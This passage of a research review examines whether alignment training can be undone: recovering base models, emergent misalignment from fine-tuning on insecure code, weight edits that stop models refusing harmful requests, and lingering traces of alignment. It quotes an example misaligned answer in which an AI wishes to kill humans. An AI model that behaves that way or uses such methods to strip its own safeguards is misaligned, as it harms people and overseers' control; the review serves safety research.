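Nobody outside OpenAI can say how large the "some error" in Morris's claim is. Calculating the KL divergence between the base model and the recovered model requires probabilities from both, and only the recovered model is public. Morris's samples don't show how large the error is either, because a model can write natural text without writing the way its base did.

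Suppose 30% of the documents in a model's pretraining data were computer code. Without a prompt, the base model would start a document with code about 30% of the time. If someone tried to recover the base model by training the aligned version on web pages, the recovered model might start with code only 5% of the time, because it had learned the mix of documents in its new training data. Every sample from either model might still look natural, and without the base model or its pretraining data, nobody could tell that 5% was wrong.

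Natural-looking text could even be evidence that a recovery is inaccurate. VentureBeat noted that some critics thought gpt-oss was trained heavily on synthetic data, which is text written by other models. If much of that data was used in pretraining, the real base model may have written less like the web than Morris's version does.

When a base model is recovered from its siblings, an outsider can check the result without seeing the original by measuring how poorly it fits the siblings' weights. In a test on Stable Diffusion, Horwitz and colleagues found that this misfit had a correlation of 0.994 with the true error. Morris's approach lacks such a check. Even a very good fit to web text doesn't show that the original distribution was recovered, because a model that learned the web from scratch could fit it just as well.

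The next step is to try the same kind of recovery on a model whose base is public. Morris told VentureBeat that he planned to compare results on instruct models, such as those from Qwen, that don't have gpt-oss's reasoning training. With a public base, researchers could measure the model's distance from it before and after the attempt. They should include kinds of text that the recovery data left out, such as code or other languages. If the model moved closer to its base only on web text, it might just have learned more about web text, but if it also moved closer on the other kinds, it would be recovering behavior from before alignment.

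*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) compares how well the random choices of base and instruction-tuned models match a target distribution. It uses total variation distance, which is 0 when the two distributions match and 1 when they don't overlap. For Qwen2.5 7B, the distance was 0.203 for the base model and 0.540 for the instruction-tuned one. Because the base model is public, an attempt to recover it from the tuned model would have a known score to aim for.

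As with refusal rates, though, two models with the same score may still produce different outputs. Qwen2.5-Coder starts from the same base and was pretrained on trillions more tokens, yet it scored 0.168, much closer to the base than the instruction-tuned model did. Even a good recovery of Qwen would be indirect evidence about gpt-oss, because OpenAI may have changed its model more or in different ways.

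### Does misalignment bring the base model back?

Some researchers suspect that base-model behaviour can also return by accident. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) found in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* that fine-tuning a language model to write insecure code made it behave badly on subjects unrelated to code. This is known as emergent misalignment. An early online post, *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned*, proposed that this training had removed GPT-4o's restraints and was returning it toward its base model. But OpenAI has not released that base model, so outsiders could not compare it with the fine-tuned one.

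Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, took up the idea with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which does have a public base. Giordani compared the base model, the aligned "instruct" model, and a misaligned model made by fine-tuning the instruct model on insecure code. For each model, Giordani added up the log-probabilities of the tokens in the same harmful answer, in which an AI wishes it could kill humans who are dangerous to it. The base and misaligned models gave the answer similar probabilities, and the instruct model gave it a much lower one.

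The likely next words after "I wish I could" followed the same pattern. The instruct model's predictions were concentrated on a few words such as "help" and "provide". Those of the base and misaligned models were more widely spread and included "control" and "erase". Giordani concludes that training on insecure code erodes alignment and lets the base model's behaviour re-emerge, much as elasticity would suggest.

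These results show that the harmful answer was already fairly likely under the base model, and that training on insecure code undid much of what alignment had done to suppress it. But similar probabilities on harmful answers are weak evidence that the model has generally returned to its base state. Suppose the instruct model gives "help" a probability of 0.9 and divides the remaining 0.1 among all other words. If later training cuts "help" to 0.5, the other words, from "erase" to "paint" and "sing", share 0.5 and become five times as likely on average. A harmful answer can therefore become more likely just because the model's predictions have become less concentrated. A useful check would be to run the same comparison on harmless answers that are equally unlikely under the instruct model.

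Giordani also used the average difference between the instruct and base models' internal activity on insecure code to define an "alignment direction" at each layer. Along this direction, the misaligned model was near the instruct model in the early layers and closer to the base model in the deeper ones. Giordani calls this the strongest evidence for erosion up to that point in the paper.

However, a position along one line can be misleading. If the base model is at (0, 0) on a map and the instruct model is at (10, 0), a misaligned model at (4, 30) is closer to the base along the line between them but about 30 units from both. This measurement would therefore show a partial return even if fine-tuning had moved the model somewhere quite new. The test texts also came from the insecure-code dataset, so they provide little evidence of how the models differ on ordinary text.

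Training on insecure code can also make base models misaligned, although they have had no alignment training to undo. At least some of the effect must therefore come from what models learn from the new data.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) provide more evidence for this in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They fine-tuned six aligned models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, in 12 combinations of model and dataset. Before fine-tuning, they measured how close each of 822 test prompts was to the training prompts in the model's internal representations. After fine-tuning, the closer prompts drew more harmful answers. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning.

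Li and colleagues also rewrote training examples from advice into code, or from code into advice, while keeping their content, and misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. This suggests that narrow training doesn't simply strip away alignment, because if it did, the form of the new data should matter less.

The correlation of −0.73 probably overstates how well distance predicts any single answer, because Li and colleagues averaged prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the layer with the best correlation, though they found the pattern across many layers. Open-ended prompts also tended to lie closer to the three advice datasets, which could explain part of the correlation for those datasets, but this was not a clear problem for insecure code.

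Erosion could still explain part of the damage, since training might weaken alignment most on prompts that resemble the new data. Giordani argues for a mechanism shared across subjects, because one of the main internal differences between the base and instruct models on insecure code closely resembled the main difference on toxic answers. Li and colleagues found less overlap between misaligned models. In Olmo 3.1 32B, they identified the internal direction associated with misalignment after training on insecure code. Removing that direction from a version trained on bad medical advice increased misalignment, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that every kind of bad data weakens a single safety mechanism.

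A more direct test would follow Bach and colleagues by measuring the misaligned model's KL divergence from both the base and instruct models, preferably on ordinary prompts. Researchers could run it on Giordani's misaligned model, because the weights of both comparison models are public.

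## Does a model that behaves like its base model again still carry traces of alignment?

Even after further training returns an aligned model's safety score to the base model's level, traces of alignment could remain and affect how the model responds to later training. Huang and colleagues give the fullest account of how this might happen. They derive an equation for how fine-tuning changes the alignment score, use it to predict that a previously aligned model will become aligned again faster than a never-aligned model becomes aligned, and test the prediction on three language models.

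### What the alignment score leaves out

For one prompt x, the alignment score S is the total probability of the aligned answers:

S = Σ π(y | x), summed over the aligned answers y

where π(y | x) is the probability the model gives to answer y. The full score averages this over prompts. In practice, researchers sample answers to many prompts, have another model judge them, and report the share that pass.

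The model's whole distribution over answers is then a mixture of two parts:

π = S · π⁺ + (1 − S) · π⁻

Here π⁺ is what remains after dropping every non-aligned answer and rescaling the rest to sum to 1, and π⁻ is the same for the non-aligned answers. The score fixes how much probability each group gets in total, but not how the answers within a group share it. Suppose that a prompt has only four possible answers:

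| Model | Safe answer 1 | Safe answer 2 | Unsafe answer 1 | Unsafe answer 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Aligned | 0.76 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Reversed | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

Alignment training used safe answer 1 as its example, so that answer gained most of the probability. Training on unsafe answers then cut the probability of each safe answer to a quarter and quadrupled that of each unsafe answer. The score is back at 0.20, but safe answer 1 now has 95% of the safe answers' combined probability, up from 50% in the base model. Huang and colleagues call this kind of trace a "posterior imprint".

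A model can match its base model's score and still carry many traces of alignment. Four answer probabilities that sum to 1 have three degrees of freedom, and matching the score removes only one. A real model has vastly more possible answers, but matching the score still removes only one degree of freedom. The unsafe examples also contain no information about how the base model divided probability among safe answers, so training on them is unlikely to restore that division.

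### The driving force and the rebound force

The equation is easiest to follow when each answer is a single token and training on one token directly changes only that token's own raw score. Huang and colleagues call this the identity kernel. One small step of supervised training toward a target distribution p then changes the alignment score by approximately

ΔS = η · S(1 − S) · [ (π⁺ − π⁻) · p − S · Σ(π⁺)² + (1 − S) · Σ(π⁻)² ]

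where η is the learning rate. The first term in the brackets is the driving force. It measures how much more the training data overlap with the model's aligned answers than with its non-aligned ones. The other two terms make up the rebound force, which depends only on the model's current probabilities. Each sum of squares measures how concentrated a group is: it equals 1 if the group has one answer and 0.1 if it has ten equally likely answers.

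Now retrain the base model and the reversed model on safe answer 1:

| | Driving force | Rebound force | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.50 | −0.2 × 0.500 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Reversed | 0.95 | −0.2 × 0.905 + 0.8 × 0.5 ≈ 0.22 | 1.17 |

The factor S(1 − S) is 0.16 for both models, so the reversed model's score initially rises about 46% faster. Huang and colleagues call this rehearsal priming.

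The reversed model's advantage depends on retraining it with the same safe answer as before. If the new data contained only safe answer 2, the reversed model's total would be 0.27, about a third of the base model's. With an even mix of both safe answers, it would be 0.72, 10% below the base model's. By this formula, a trace speeds up realignment toward what the model learned before and can slow alignment toward anything else.

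The formula for the "rebound force" doesn't include the base model, although the name suggests a pull toward it. In the example, the rebound force on the base model is +0.30, which pushes it away from its starting point. Fine-tuning adjusts a model according to the difference between the training data and the model's current predictions, and the rebound force is the part that comes from the predictions. If the data matched those predictions, this part would cancel the part that comes from the data, and the model would not change. Pretraining can still affect the rebound force indirectly, because it helped shape the current predictions.

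For longer answers, the equation adds up contributions from every token position, weighting each by how likely the model is to reach that position. It also replaces the identity kernel with a general one, which describes how much training on one prediction shifts another. Huang and colleagues assume that the relative pattern of these influences stays roughly stable during fine-tuning. They can't measure the forces directly in a large model, so they present their experiments as a test of the theory's predictions. The derivation also assumes plain gradient descent, whereas the experiments used AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each update.

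The theory covers supervised fine-tuning on limited data. Huang and colleagues say it is unclear whether the theory holds at industrial scale, and they leave preference training and reinforcement learning to future work. The equation may therefore not describe the models that people most want to reverse.

The formula predicts that models aligned on less varied data will lose safety faster. Take a model with a score of 0.90 and two equally likely unsafe answers. If its only safe answer is one stock refusal, the rebound force is −0.85. If it has ten equally likely refusals, the force is −0.04. To test this, Huang and colleagues built four sets of safe answers to the same harmful prompts: one fixed refusal, ten refusal sentences, ordinary safe answers written by Qwen3 8B, and those answers rewritten in ten styles. They aligned models on each set, then trained them further on unsafe answers or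 on harmless general instructions. Compared at the same safety rate, models with narrower alignment data lost safety faster in both cases. This fits the formula, but it also fits the simpler idea that varied examples teach a more general habit of declining.

### Testing for faster realignment

In the main experiments, a model first learns some behaviour, then trains on the opposite until its score is back at the baseline, and then trains on the first kind of data again. Huang and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and the base version of Qwen3 8B, each after a short warm-up on general instructions. They left Qwen out of the safety tests because its base version already had some safety alignment.

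They ran four versions of the experiment. One used safe and then unsafe answers to prompts from BeaverTails. Another used bad advice, which causes emergent misalignment, and then good advice. The other two used film reviews, one starting with favourable reviews and the other with unfavourable ones. Each stage used 8,192 examples, and they repeated the runs with three random seeds that changed the order and selection of the data.

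A model that starts the third stage with a higher score would have a head start, so the researchers matched scores by checking each step of the second stage for a checkpoint whose measured score was within 0.005 of the baseline. For misalignment, they allowed a difference of 0.03 because they had only 44 test prompts. In all four versions, models that had trained for longer in the first stage learned faster in the third. This was also true of bad behaviour, as a misaligned model that had apparently been repaired by training on good advice became misaligned again after only a few steps of training on bad advice.

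The matching is less exact than the thresholds suggest, because with 1,000 sampled answers the standard error of a score is up to 0.016, about three times the tolerance. But starting a percentage point or two ahead probably wouldn't produce a consistent trend across four levels of first-stage training.

A bigger concern is that, in the safety version, the first and third stages share a writing style that the second lacks. Qwen3 8B wrote the safe answers, while the unsafe answers came from BeaverTails itself. Huang and colleagues used Qwen's answers because their base models had fitted the original safe answers poorly. Perhaps safe answers came back quickly because the models had retained some of Qwen's style.

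In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few aligned examples at first seemed to erase misalignment almost immediately. But when the researchers normalised a seemingly minor property of the training data while keeping its meaning, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. The speed of a change in behaviour can therefore depend on features of the data that have little to do with alignment. Huang and colleagues could check for this by having the same model write both the safe and the unsafe answers.

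### How much of the trace comes from alignment?

Faster realignment is indirect evidence of a trace. Huang and colleagues also looked for one in the model's output probabilities. They took checkpoints of Gemma 2 2B from the end of the second stage, with scores matched to the baseline, and measured the average log-probability per token of the first-stage training data. Values closer to zero mean that the model finds the text more likely. These are some of the results, by the number of steps in the first stage:

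| Data and seed | Base model | 128 steps | 256 steps | 512 steps | 1,024 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, seed 1 | −1.376 | −1.152 | −1.103 | −1.064 | −1.041 |
| BeaverTails, seed 2 | −1.392 | −1.151 | −1.122 | −1.085 | −1.051 |
| Favourable reviews, seed 1 | −3.000 | −2.893 | −2.885 | −2.881 | −2.874 |
| Misalignment, seed 1 | −2.318 | −2.080 | −2.111 | −1.925 | −2.131 |
| Misalignment, seed 3 | −2.342 | −2.222 | −2.237 | −2.200 | −2.159 |

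No reversed model returned to the base model's value in any task or seed, but that doesn't establish that alignment caused the whole gap.

Most of the gap is present after the shortest first stage, which is 128 steps long. On BeaverTails, the gap after 128 steps is 67–71% as large as the gap after 1,024 steps, depending on the seed. On film reviews, it is 85–89% as large. Either the first 128 steps leave most of the trace, or something other than the first stage produces much of the gap.

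The second stage is a plausible explanation for the gap. Training on unfavourable film reviews teaches a model how film reviews are written, which should make favourable ones more likely as well. Similarly, training on unsafe answers to BeaverTails prompts teaches a model something about the form of answers to those prompts. The base model in the comparison had no second stage, and no control went through only the second stage. The warm-up on general instructions could also add to the gap if the reference is the model from before the warm-up, which is unclear because Huang and colleagues call it only "the base model".

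The differences among the reversed models are better evidence, because all of them went through a second stage. On BeaverTails, going from 128 to 1,024 first-stage steps raised the log-probability by 0.100 to 0.111 per token. If these are natural logarithms, a rise of 0.111 makes each token about 12% more likely on average, and a 50-token answer roughly 250 times more likely. For film reviews, the rise was only 0.014 to 0.019 per token. The comparison is still imperfect, because a model with a longer first stage may have needed a longer second stage to return to the baseline.

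These measurements also use the texts that the models trained on, so some of the trace may be memory of particular answers, which more training would strengthen. Measuring the log-probability of new safe answers, in the same style and from the same source, would show how much of the trace extends beyond the answers used in training.

The misalignment results are noisy. In seed 1, the model with the longest first stage gave the data a lower probability than the one with the shortest, and in all three seeds the probability dropped between 128 and 256 steps. The overall increase is clearest for safety and film reviews.

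Traces also appear in a model's internal activity. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a model that became misaligned after training on insecure code and then received corrective training on health data. The corrective training reduced the activity of an internal feature called the "toxic persona", but not to its original level. This is more direct evidence of an incomplete return than the model's answers can give, but it doesn't show that the remaining activity would speed up a relapse.

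### Does deeper alignment reverse faster?

Ji and colleagues argue that deeper alignment reverses faster, whereas Huang and colleagues found that their models returned quickly to the baseline at every depth of alignment. These findings may conflict less than they appear to, because "faster" can mean either a steeper curve or an earlier return to the baseline.

Suppose two models have alignment scores of 0.70 and 0.95, and both reach a baseline of 0.40 after 50 steps of reverse fine-tuning. The more aligned model loses an average of 0.011 per step and the other loses 0.006. Deeper alignment therefore reverses almost twice as fast when measured by loss per step, but no faster or slower when measured by the number of steps needed to reach the baseline.

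Even the slope depends on whether the researcher plots the score, S, or its log-odds, log(S / (1 − S)). In the single-token formula, the total in brackets is the rate at which the log-odds of an aligned answer change, and multiplying it by S(1 − S) gives the rate at which the score changes. Take a model with one safe answer and two equally likely unsafe ones, and train it on one of the unsafe answers. The total is −1.35 at a score of 0.90 and −1.49 at 0.99, so the log-odds fall 10% faster in the more aligned model. But S(1 − S) is 0.09 in the first case and 0.0099 in the second, so the more aligned model's score at first falls about eight times more slowly. The same theory can therefore support or contradict Ji and colleagues' claim, depending on the scale.

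How soon a model reaches the baseline is a better test. A model that starts at 0.99 has to pass 0.90 on the way down. If it were then identical to a model that had started at 0.90, it would behave the same way from there and reach the baseline later than that model. It could get there sooner only if the two models differed at the same score. Ji and colleagues' results imply such a difference, which is itself a trace. Their models with more positive training started higher and finished lower, so the curves must have crossed, and from that point two models with equal scores responded differently to the same kind of data.

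Huang and colleagues found a rapid return at every depth, which could happen without such a difference. Their score matching already identifies the step at which each model reaches the baseline, so comparing those steps across depths would test the stronger claim. Repeating the comparison with Ji and colleagues' data and models would also help, because the two teams used different base models and safe answers.

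### How long do traces last?

*Lost but not erased* (Plantinga, Moore and colleagues, 2026), a study of speech recognition, includes a control that Huang and colleagues' experiments lack. It trained models on one language and then switched them abruptly to another, to imitate children who lose their first language after international adoption. In the group that learned German and then French, accuracy on German fell to 25.9%, almost the same as the 25.4% it got with shuffled input in place of the real audio representation.

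When these models learned German again, they reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than models that had learned only French, and in 12.8% fewer steps than models that had learned English and then French. Learning another language first therefore saved only about 2%, and nearly all of the advantage came from having learned German. A similar control for alignment would first train a model on something unrelated to safety, match its safety score to that of the model with earlier safety training, and then begin alignment training. Any advantage the model with earlier safety training still had would then come from that training.

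The German trace was mostly in the earliest layers, which process basic features of sound. When Plantinga and colleagues swapped these layers with those of a French-only model, the gap in relearning speed shrank more than when they swapped later layers. More training on the first language didn't always leave a stronger trace. On average, the trace peaked after roughly 5,000 to 6,700 updates and then declined slightly.

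Whether a trace disappears probably depends on how long the later training lasts. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) pretrained small transformers on an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of the grammar's rules. The models soon stopped using the omitted rules in the text they generated, but could still interpret them in a prompt and use them to predict what came next. They lost this ability only after orders of magnitude more training.

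The models appear to have stopped using the deleted rules because the training data consistently pushed in that direction, while their internal representations of the rules appear to have faded because small random changes to the weights accumulated. The number of steps needed to suppress the behaviour was inversely proportional to the learning rate, and the number needed to lose the representations was inversely proportional to its square, so at a tenth of the learning rate, suppression would take ten times as long and the loss of representations a hundred times as long. A low learning rate therefore leaves a longer period in which a model has stopped a behaviour but could easily resume it.

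Luo and colleagues then retrained the models on the full grammar. Models that had stopped using the deleted rules but still represented them relearned most levels of those rules faster than a new model could learn them. Once the representations had faded, the models relearned only the top level faster than a new model, and relearned the other levels more slowly. These relearning results come from a single seed. In a more natural test, a model trained on English and French stopped writing French well before 100 steps of English-only training. It recovered French immediately if French was added back to the data early enough, but relearned it much less well once its representations had begun to degrade.

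Huang and colleagues used learning rates of a millionth or less, and the first training stages behind their log-probability results lasted at most 1,024 steps. Their reversed models' behaviour may have changed while most of what supported the earlier behaviour remained. Luo and colleagues' results suggest that much longer training could remove such a trace but might also damage other abilities the base model had, so losing the trace wouldn't necessarily bring the model closer to its base. However, Luo and colleagues' models were losing something they had learned over a long pretraining run. Alignment training is much shorter, so its traces might fade sooner.

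Slow relearning doesn't prove that a trace is gone. In the grammar experiments, relearning became slower while the representations were still intact, because continued training kept making the deleted rules less likely and retraining had to undo this first. Similarly, a model could keep much of what it learned in alignment training but realign slowly because later training had strongly suppressed it.

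Researchers who try to make models forget particular knowledge have found the same gap between a model's test performance and its internal state. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) reports that a model can do badly on a test of the forgotten material and then recover it after a little fine-tuning, even on unrelated data. Huang and colleagues suggest this may happen because unlearning reduces the total probability of answers that contain the knowledge but leaves their relative probabilities intact. They limit this explanation to knowledge that a model gained in fine-tuning, because their theory doesn't describe pretraining.

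### Behaviour can return while a weight edit stays in place

A trace can also remain in the weights after behaviour has gone back to normal. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) edited the weights of five instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters so that the models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests. They then fine-tuned the edited models on a general dataset in which only about 0.1% of the examples were refusals, or around 260 in 262,144 training examples.

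| Model | Refusal rate before the edit | After the edit | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97% | 8% | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 1% | 51% |
| Llama 3 8B | 98% | 4% | 45% |
| Qwen3 14B | 99% | 12% | 86% |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 60% | 4% | 62% |

On average, fine-tuning reversed 69% of the edit's effect on refusals. If it had done so by undoing the edit, the weights would have moved back toward their old values. Glass and colleagues measured this as

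fraction undone = − (U · E) / (E · E)

where E is the change made by the edit and U is the change made by fine-tuning. Suppose the edit moved the weights 10 metres east. If fine-tuning moved them 20 metres north and 5 centimetres west, it undid 0.5% of the edit, although it moved the weights twice as far. In the experiments, fine-tuning never undid more than 0.79% of an edit. That maximum occurred in SOLAR, whose refusal rate had returned to its original level.

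SOLAR recovered less fully than its near-original refusal rate suggests. When Glass and colleagues fine-tuned the unedited version on the same data, its refusal rate rose from 60% to 79%. The edited version reached only 62%, so the edit may still have been suppressing some refusals. For the other four models, the original rate is a reasonable comparison, because fine-tuning without an edit changed the refusal rate by no more than three percentage points.

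Reinforcement learning, by contrast, barely changed the refusal rate. After about 420 steps on another dataset, the edited models refused 7% of harmful requests on average, compared with 6% right after the edit. This isn't a fair comparison of methods, because the two kinds of training differed in their data, learning rates and length. Glass and colleagues think the supervised data pushed harder toward refusal because it included written refusals for the models to copy.

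It isn't clear whether the refusals came back through existing circuits that the edit hadn't changed or through new ones. Fine-tuning changed the weights about 2.9 times as much along the edited direction as along random directions, but most of that change didn't restore the old pattern. The measurements cover only the main matrices that contained the edit, and they would not detect a nonlinear way of cancelling its effect.

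These models lost their refusals and then regained them, the opposite direction from Huang and colleagues' reversed models. They are still a clear example of behaviour returning while the weights do not. Someone who checked only for the edit would find it almost intact and might wrongly conclude that the model no longer refused. But a lasting difference in weights matters less if it has no effect on outputs or later training. Glass and colleagues didn't test whether the edited models would lose their refusals again more easily than models that were never edited.

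## Can alignment training change a model irreversibly?

The traces that remain after reversal might fade with enough further training, but alignment training could also make permanent changes. The argument is that training takes many starting points to similar end points, so the end point doesn't identify the start. Training discards information that its objective doesn't reward, and it may leave a model in a region from which ordinary further training doesn't return it to its starting point.

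### Why training is hard to run backwards

Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams (2015) state the first two steps most clearly in *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning*, where they were trying to run training in reverse. They point out that optimisation ideally takes every starting point to the same optimum, which leaves "no hope of inversion".

Suppose the best value for a weight is 3, and each training step halves the weight's distance from it. After ten steps, a weight that started at 1 is at 2.998, and one that started at 5 is at 3.002. With unlimited precision, doubling the distance ten times would recover either starting value. A computer that keeps two decimal places stores 3.00 for both, so the difference is lost. Reversing the ten steps would also magnify a rounding error of 0.005 to about 5.

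Maclaurin and colleagues used gradient descent with momentum, in which each update carries over a share of the previous one. If the share is 90%, reversing a step means dividing by 0.9, so a rounding error grows about 38,000-fold over 100 steps. They avoided this by saving the information that rounding destroys, which averages about 0.15 bits per weight per step. Their method reverses training exactly, but it also needs the original training data in the original order to recompute each update.

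For a model with 7 billion weights and a run of 10,000 steps, the saved bits would fill about 1.3 terabytes. Keeping a copy of the starting weights instead would take only about 14 gigabytes.

The argument is weaker for alignment training than for training from scratch, because alignment runs are too short to erase their starting point. In the Mistral models that Horwitz and colleagues aligned, a typical weight moved by only about 0.00001. The aligned weights therefore approximately preserve most of what the base weights held, although small changes to many weights can add up to a large change in outputs.

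If training completely erased a model's history, enough reverse fine-tuning would erase alignment too. Training can therefore both erase a model's original state and prevent a return to it only if it erases some things and keeps others. For instance, alignment might destroy the base model's exact probabilities for unhelpful answers, while later training fails to remove a preference for the assistant's style. Anyone trying to restore the base model would then have to recover those probabilities and remove that preference.

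### Irreversible for whom?

A change is irreversible in principle if two different base models would become exactly the same aligned model, because nobody could tell from the aligned model alone which base it came from. Rounding makes such collisions possible, but the two base models might be so similar that restoring the wrong one wouldn't matter.

More often, a change is irreversible only for people who lack both the original weights and the pretraining data. An outsider with all the pretraining data, the code and the random seeds could in theory train the base model again, though this would be expensive. For most models, outsiders have neither the weights nor the data.

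Researchers can easily mistake a reversal that takes a lot of training for an impossible one. If 200 steps of training don't bring an ability back, 2,000 steps still might.

### Hysteresis in preference training

*The Viscosity of Logic* (Pollanen, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that a model's training path can matter. It reports hysteresis in preference training, which means that the model's final state depends on the path as well as on the final settings. Iron shows hysteresis when it stays magnetised after a magnetic field is removed.

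Pollanen trained Mistral 7B with direct preference optimization and varied its setting β. One path used β = 0.01 for 200 steps. The other used β = 0.02 for 200 steps and then β = 0.01 for another 200, so both ended at the same setting. The test compared the average log-probability per token of right and wrong answers to a few fixed questions. A positive margin means that the model favours the right answer. These are the averages over five random seeds:

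| Questions | 0.01 only | 0.02, then 0.01 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic (3) | +0.29 | −0.12 | 0.032 |
| Output format (4) | −0.76 | −1.02 | 0.021 |
| Resisting false claims (2) | −0.75 | −1.71 | 0.109 |

The p-values come from paired t-tests. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which makes fewer assumptions, gives p = 0.0625 for logic. The longer path did worse with every seed, but 0.0625 is the lowest two-sided value this test can give with five pairs, so the result could not have reached the usual 0.05 threshold.

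However, three questions provide little evidence about logic. In one run at β = 0.01, their margins were −0.62, +2.38 and −1.62. The average margin fell by 0.41 between the two paths, and a fall of about 1.2 on a single question would be enough to cause that.

The second path also had twice as much training. A third group with 400 steps at β = 0.01 would show whether passing through 0.02 mattered. If that group did just as badly, extra training would explain the result without hysteresis.

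Pollanen treats a higher β as stronger alignment pressure and concludes that too much pressure does lasting damage. But β in direct preference optimization usually sets the penalty for moving away from a reference model, as it does in Ouyang and colleagues' formula. If that is its role here, the second path began by holding the model closer to its reference. The measurements remain valid, but excess pressure becomes a doubtful explanation for them. The paths may also have used different reference models. If the second stage measured drift from the end of the first stage rather than from the base model, the two paths had different objectives even at the same β.

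Pollanen compares the effect to metal that hardens when bent, and describes the losses as irreversible under the experiment's protocol. The protocol's only attempt to undo them was 200 steps at a lower β. Pollanen did not try to return the model to its base through longer training or training on logic. Hysteresis doesn't imply that a return is impossible, since magnetised iron shows hysteresis and can still be demagnetised.

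Pollanen trained only low-rank adapters, so anyone who can detach an unmerged adapter gets the original Mistral 7B back exactly, although the change may be irreversible for someone who can only keep training the model. Anyone who claims that alignment is irreversible therefore has to specify which operations are allowed.

### What post-training makes models forget

Permanent loss is more plausible for particular facts, because later training is unlikely to restore them by chance. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert et al., 2025) compared nearly 30 models with their earlier versions on 12 benchmarks, split into about 100 parts. Some models had alignment training, while others had further training on code, mathematics or reasoning.

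They counted the questions that each model answered correctly before the training and incorrectly afterwards, and those that changed the other way. These are some of the totals, after a correction for lucky guesses:

| Model | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 10.8% | 11.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 8.2% | 11.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct | 6.7% | 8.2% |
| QwQ 32B | 5.4% | 10.3% |
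| Qwen 2.5 Math Instruct 7B | 21.4% | 6.7% |

Llama's overall score barely changed, although about a fifth of its answers did. The losses also varied by category. In mathematics, Llama lost 7.3% and gained 19.3%. In the category Harmon and colleagues call culture, it lost 25.3% and gained 3.9%. That category has only two tasks, one about sports and one about film recommendations, so the result is weak evidence about culture in general.

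Some of these changes may still be due to luck. Suppose a model reliably answers 60% of a set of four-option questions correctly and guesses at random on the rest, for an accuracy of 70%. If it guesses afresh each time, 7.5% of its answers will go from right to wrong by chance alone. The correction removes only 3%, because it applies the average error rate of 30% to lucky guesses, which actually have a 75% chance of being wrong next time. The other 4.5% would count as forgetting.

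Real models probably guess more consistently than that. INTELLECT-2, which Harmon and colleagues think changed little from its starting model, lost only 1.3% and gained 1.4%. The much larger figures for Llama are therefore unlikely to be mostly luck.

Harmon and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong answer doesn't prove a model has lost the knowledge. When they inspected individual answers, they found that some models had put the answer inside computer code, or given a number when the test required a letter. The Qwen mathematics model sometimes produced random text in several languages. Models trained further on code also seemed to forget much more when the researchers used a chat format than when they put worked examples in the prompt. Changing the prompt can't restore knowledge that is no longer in the weights, so some of the apparent forgetting was a failure to elicit knowledge the models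 still had.

### Scaling the change back

Someone who has both sets of weights can undo as much of the training as they like. Fleshman and Van Durme (2024), in *RE-Adapt*, proposed a method called partial adaptation, which keeps only a fraction λ of the change:

W(λ) = W_base + λ · (W_aligned − W_base)

If a weight is 0.70 in the base model and 0.73 in the aligned model, λ = 0.5 gives 0.715. Setting λ to 0 restores the base model exactly.

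*Improving Instruct Models for Free* (İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested nine values of λ on 18 models, using 21 language tasks with solved examples in the prompt. Every model scored best at some λ below 1. Llama 3 8B scored 59.4 as a base model, 58.3 as an instruct model and 61.9 halfway between. But the halfway model was worse at following instructions. When a judge compared each model's answers with GPT-4's, its win rate was 15.8 percentage points lower than the instruct model's. The drop was much smaller for Llama 3.3 70B, which gained 1.4 points on the language tasks over its instruct version and lost 0.9 points in win rate.

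None of the 18 models scored best at λ = 1, but this would happen by chance about 12% of the time even if λ made no difference. Stronger evidence is that 15 of the models beat both their base and instruct versions by more than half a point, often with λ near the middle.

Mixing two versions of a model doesn't always work. Harmon and colleagues mixed three post-trained models with their earlier versions, and only one improved, by a small amount. Mixtures with OpenThinker3, a reasoning model, often repeated words and never reached an answer. Harmon and colleagues suspect that these pairs of models were too far apart. A mixture of two good models can be bad, and this is more likely the further apart the two models are.

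Partial adaptation also can't show that a forgotten answer was still in the aligned model, because it mixes in the base model's weights, which could supply whatever alignment training had erased. Researchers need a test that doesn't reintroduce the answer to find out what the aligned model still holds.

### Erased, or only harder to reach?

A model's performance on a task can drop suddenly while most of its knowledge remains intact. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), a model's accuracy on an old task fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps of training on a new one. When the researchers tried to recover the old task at that point, accuracy returned to nearly 100%. At the end of training on the new task, they could still recover 96% accuracy.

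Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, found that old knowledge can even return without retraining on it. They taught a small model facts from two sets of invented biographies, A and B, and then trained it on new people whose answers overlapped only with those in B. Recall of A collapsed, then partly recovered as the same training continued without any further training on A, and later declined slowly. When the new answers overlapped with both sets, recall of both declined steadily.

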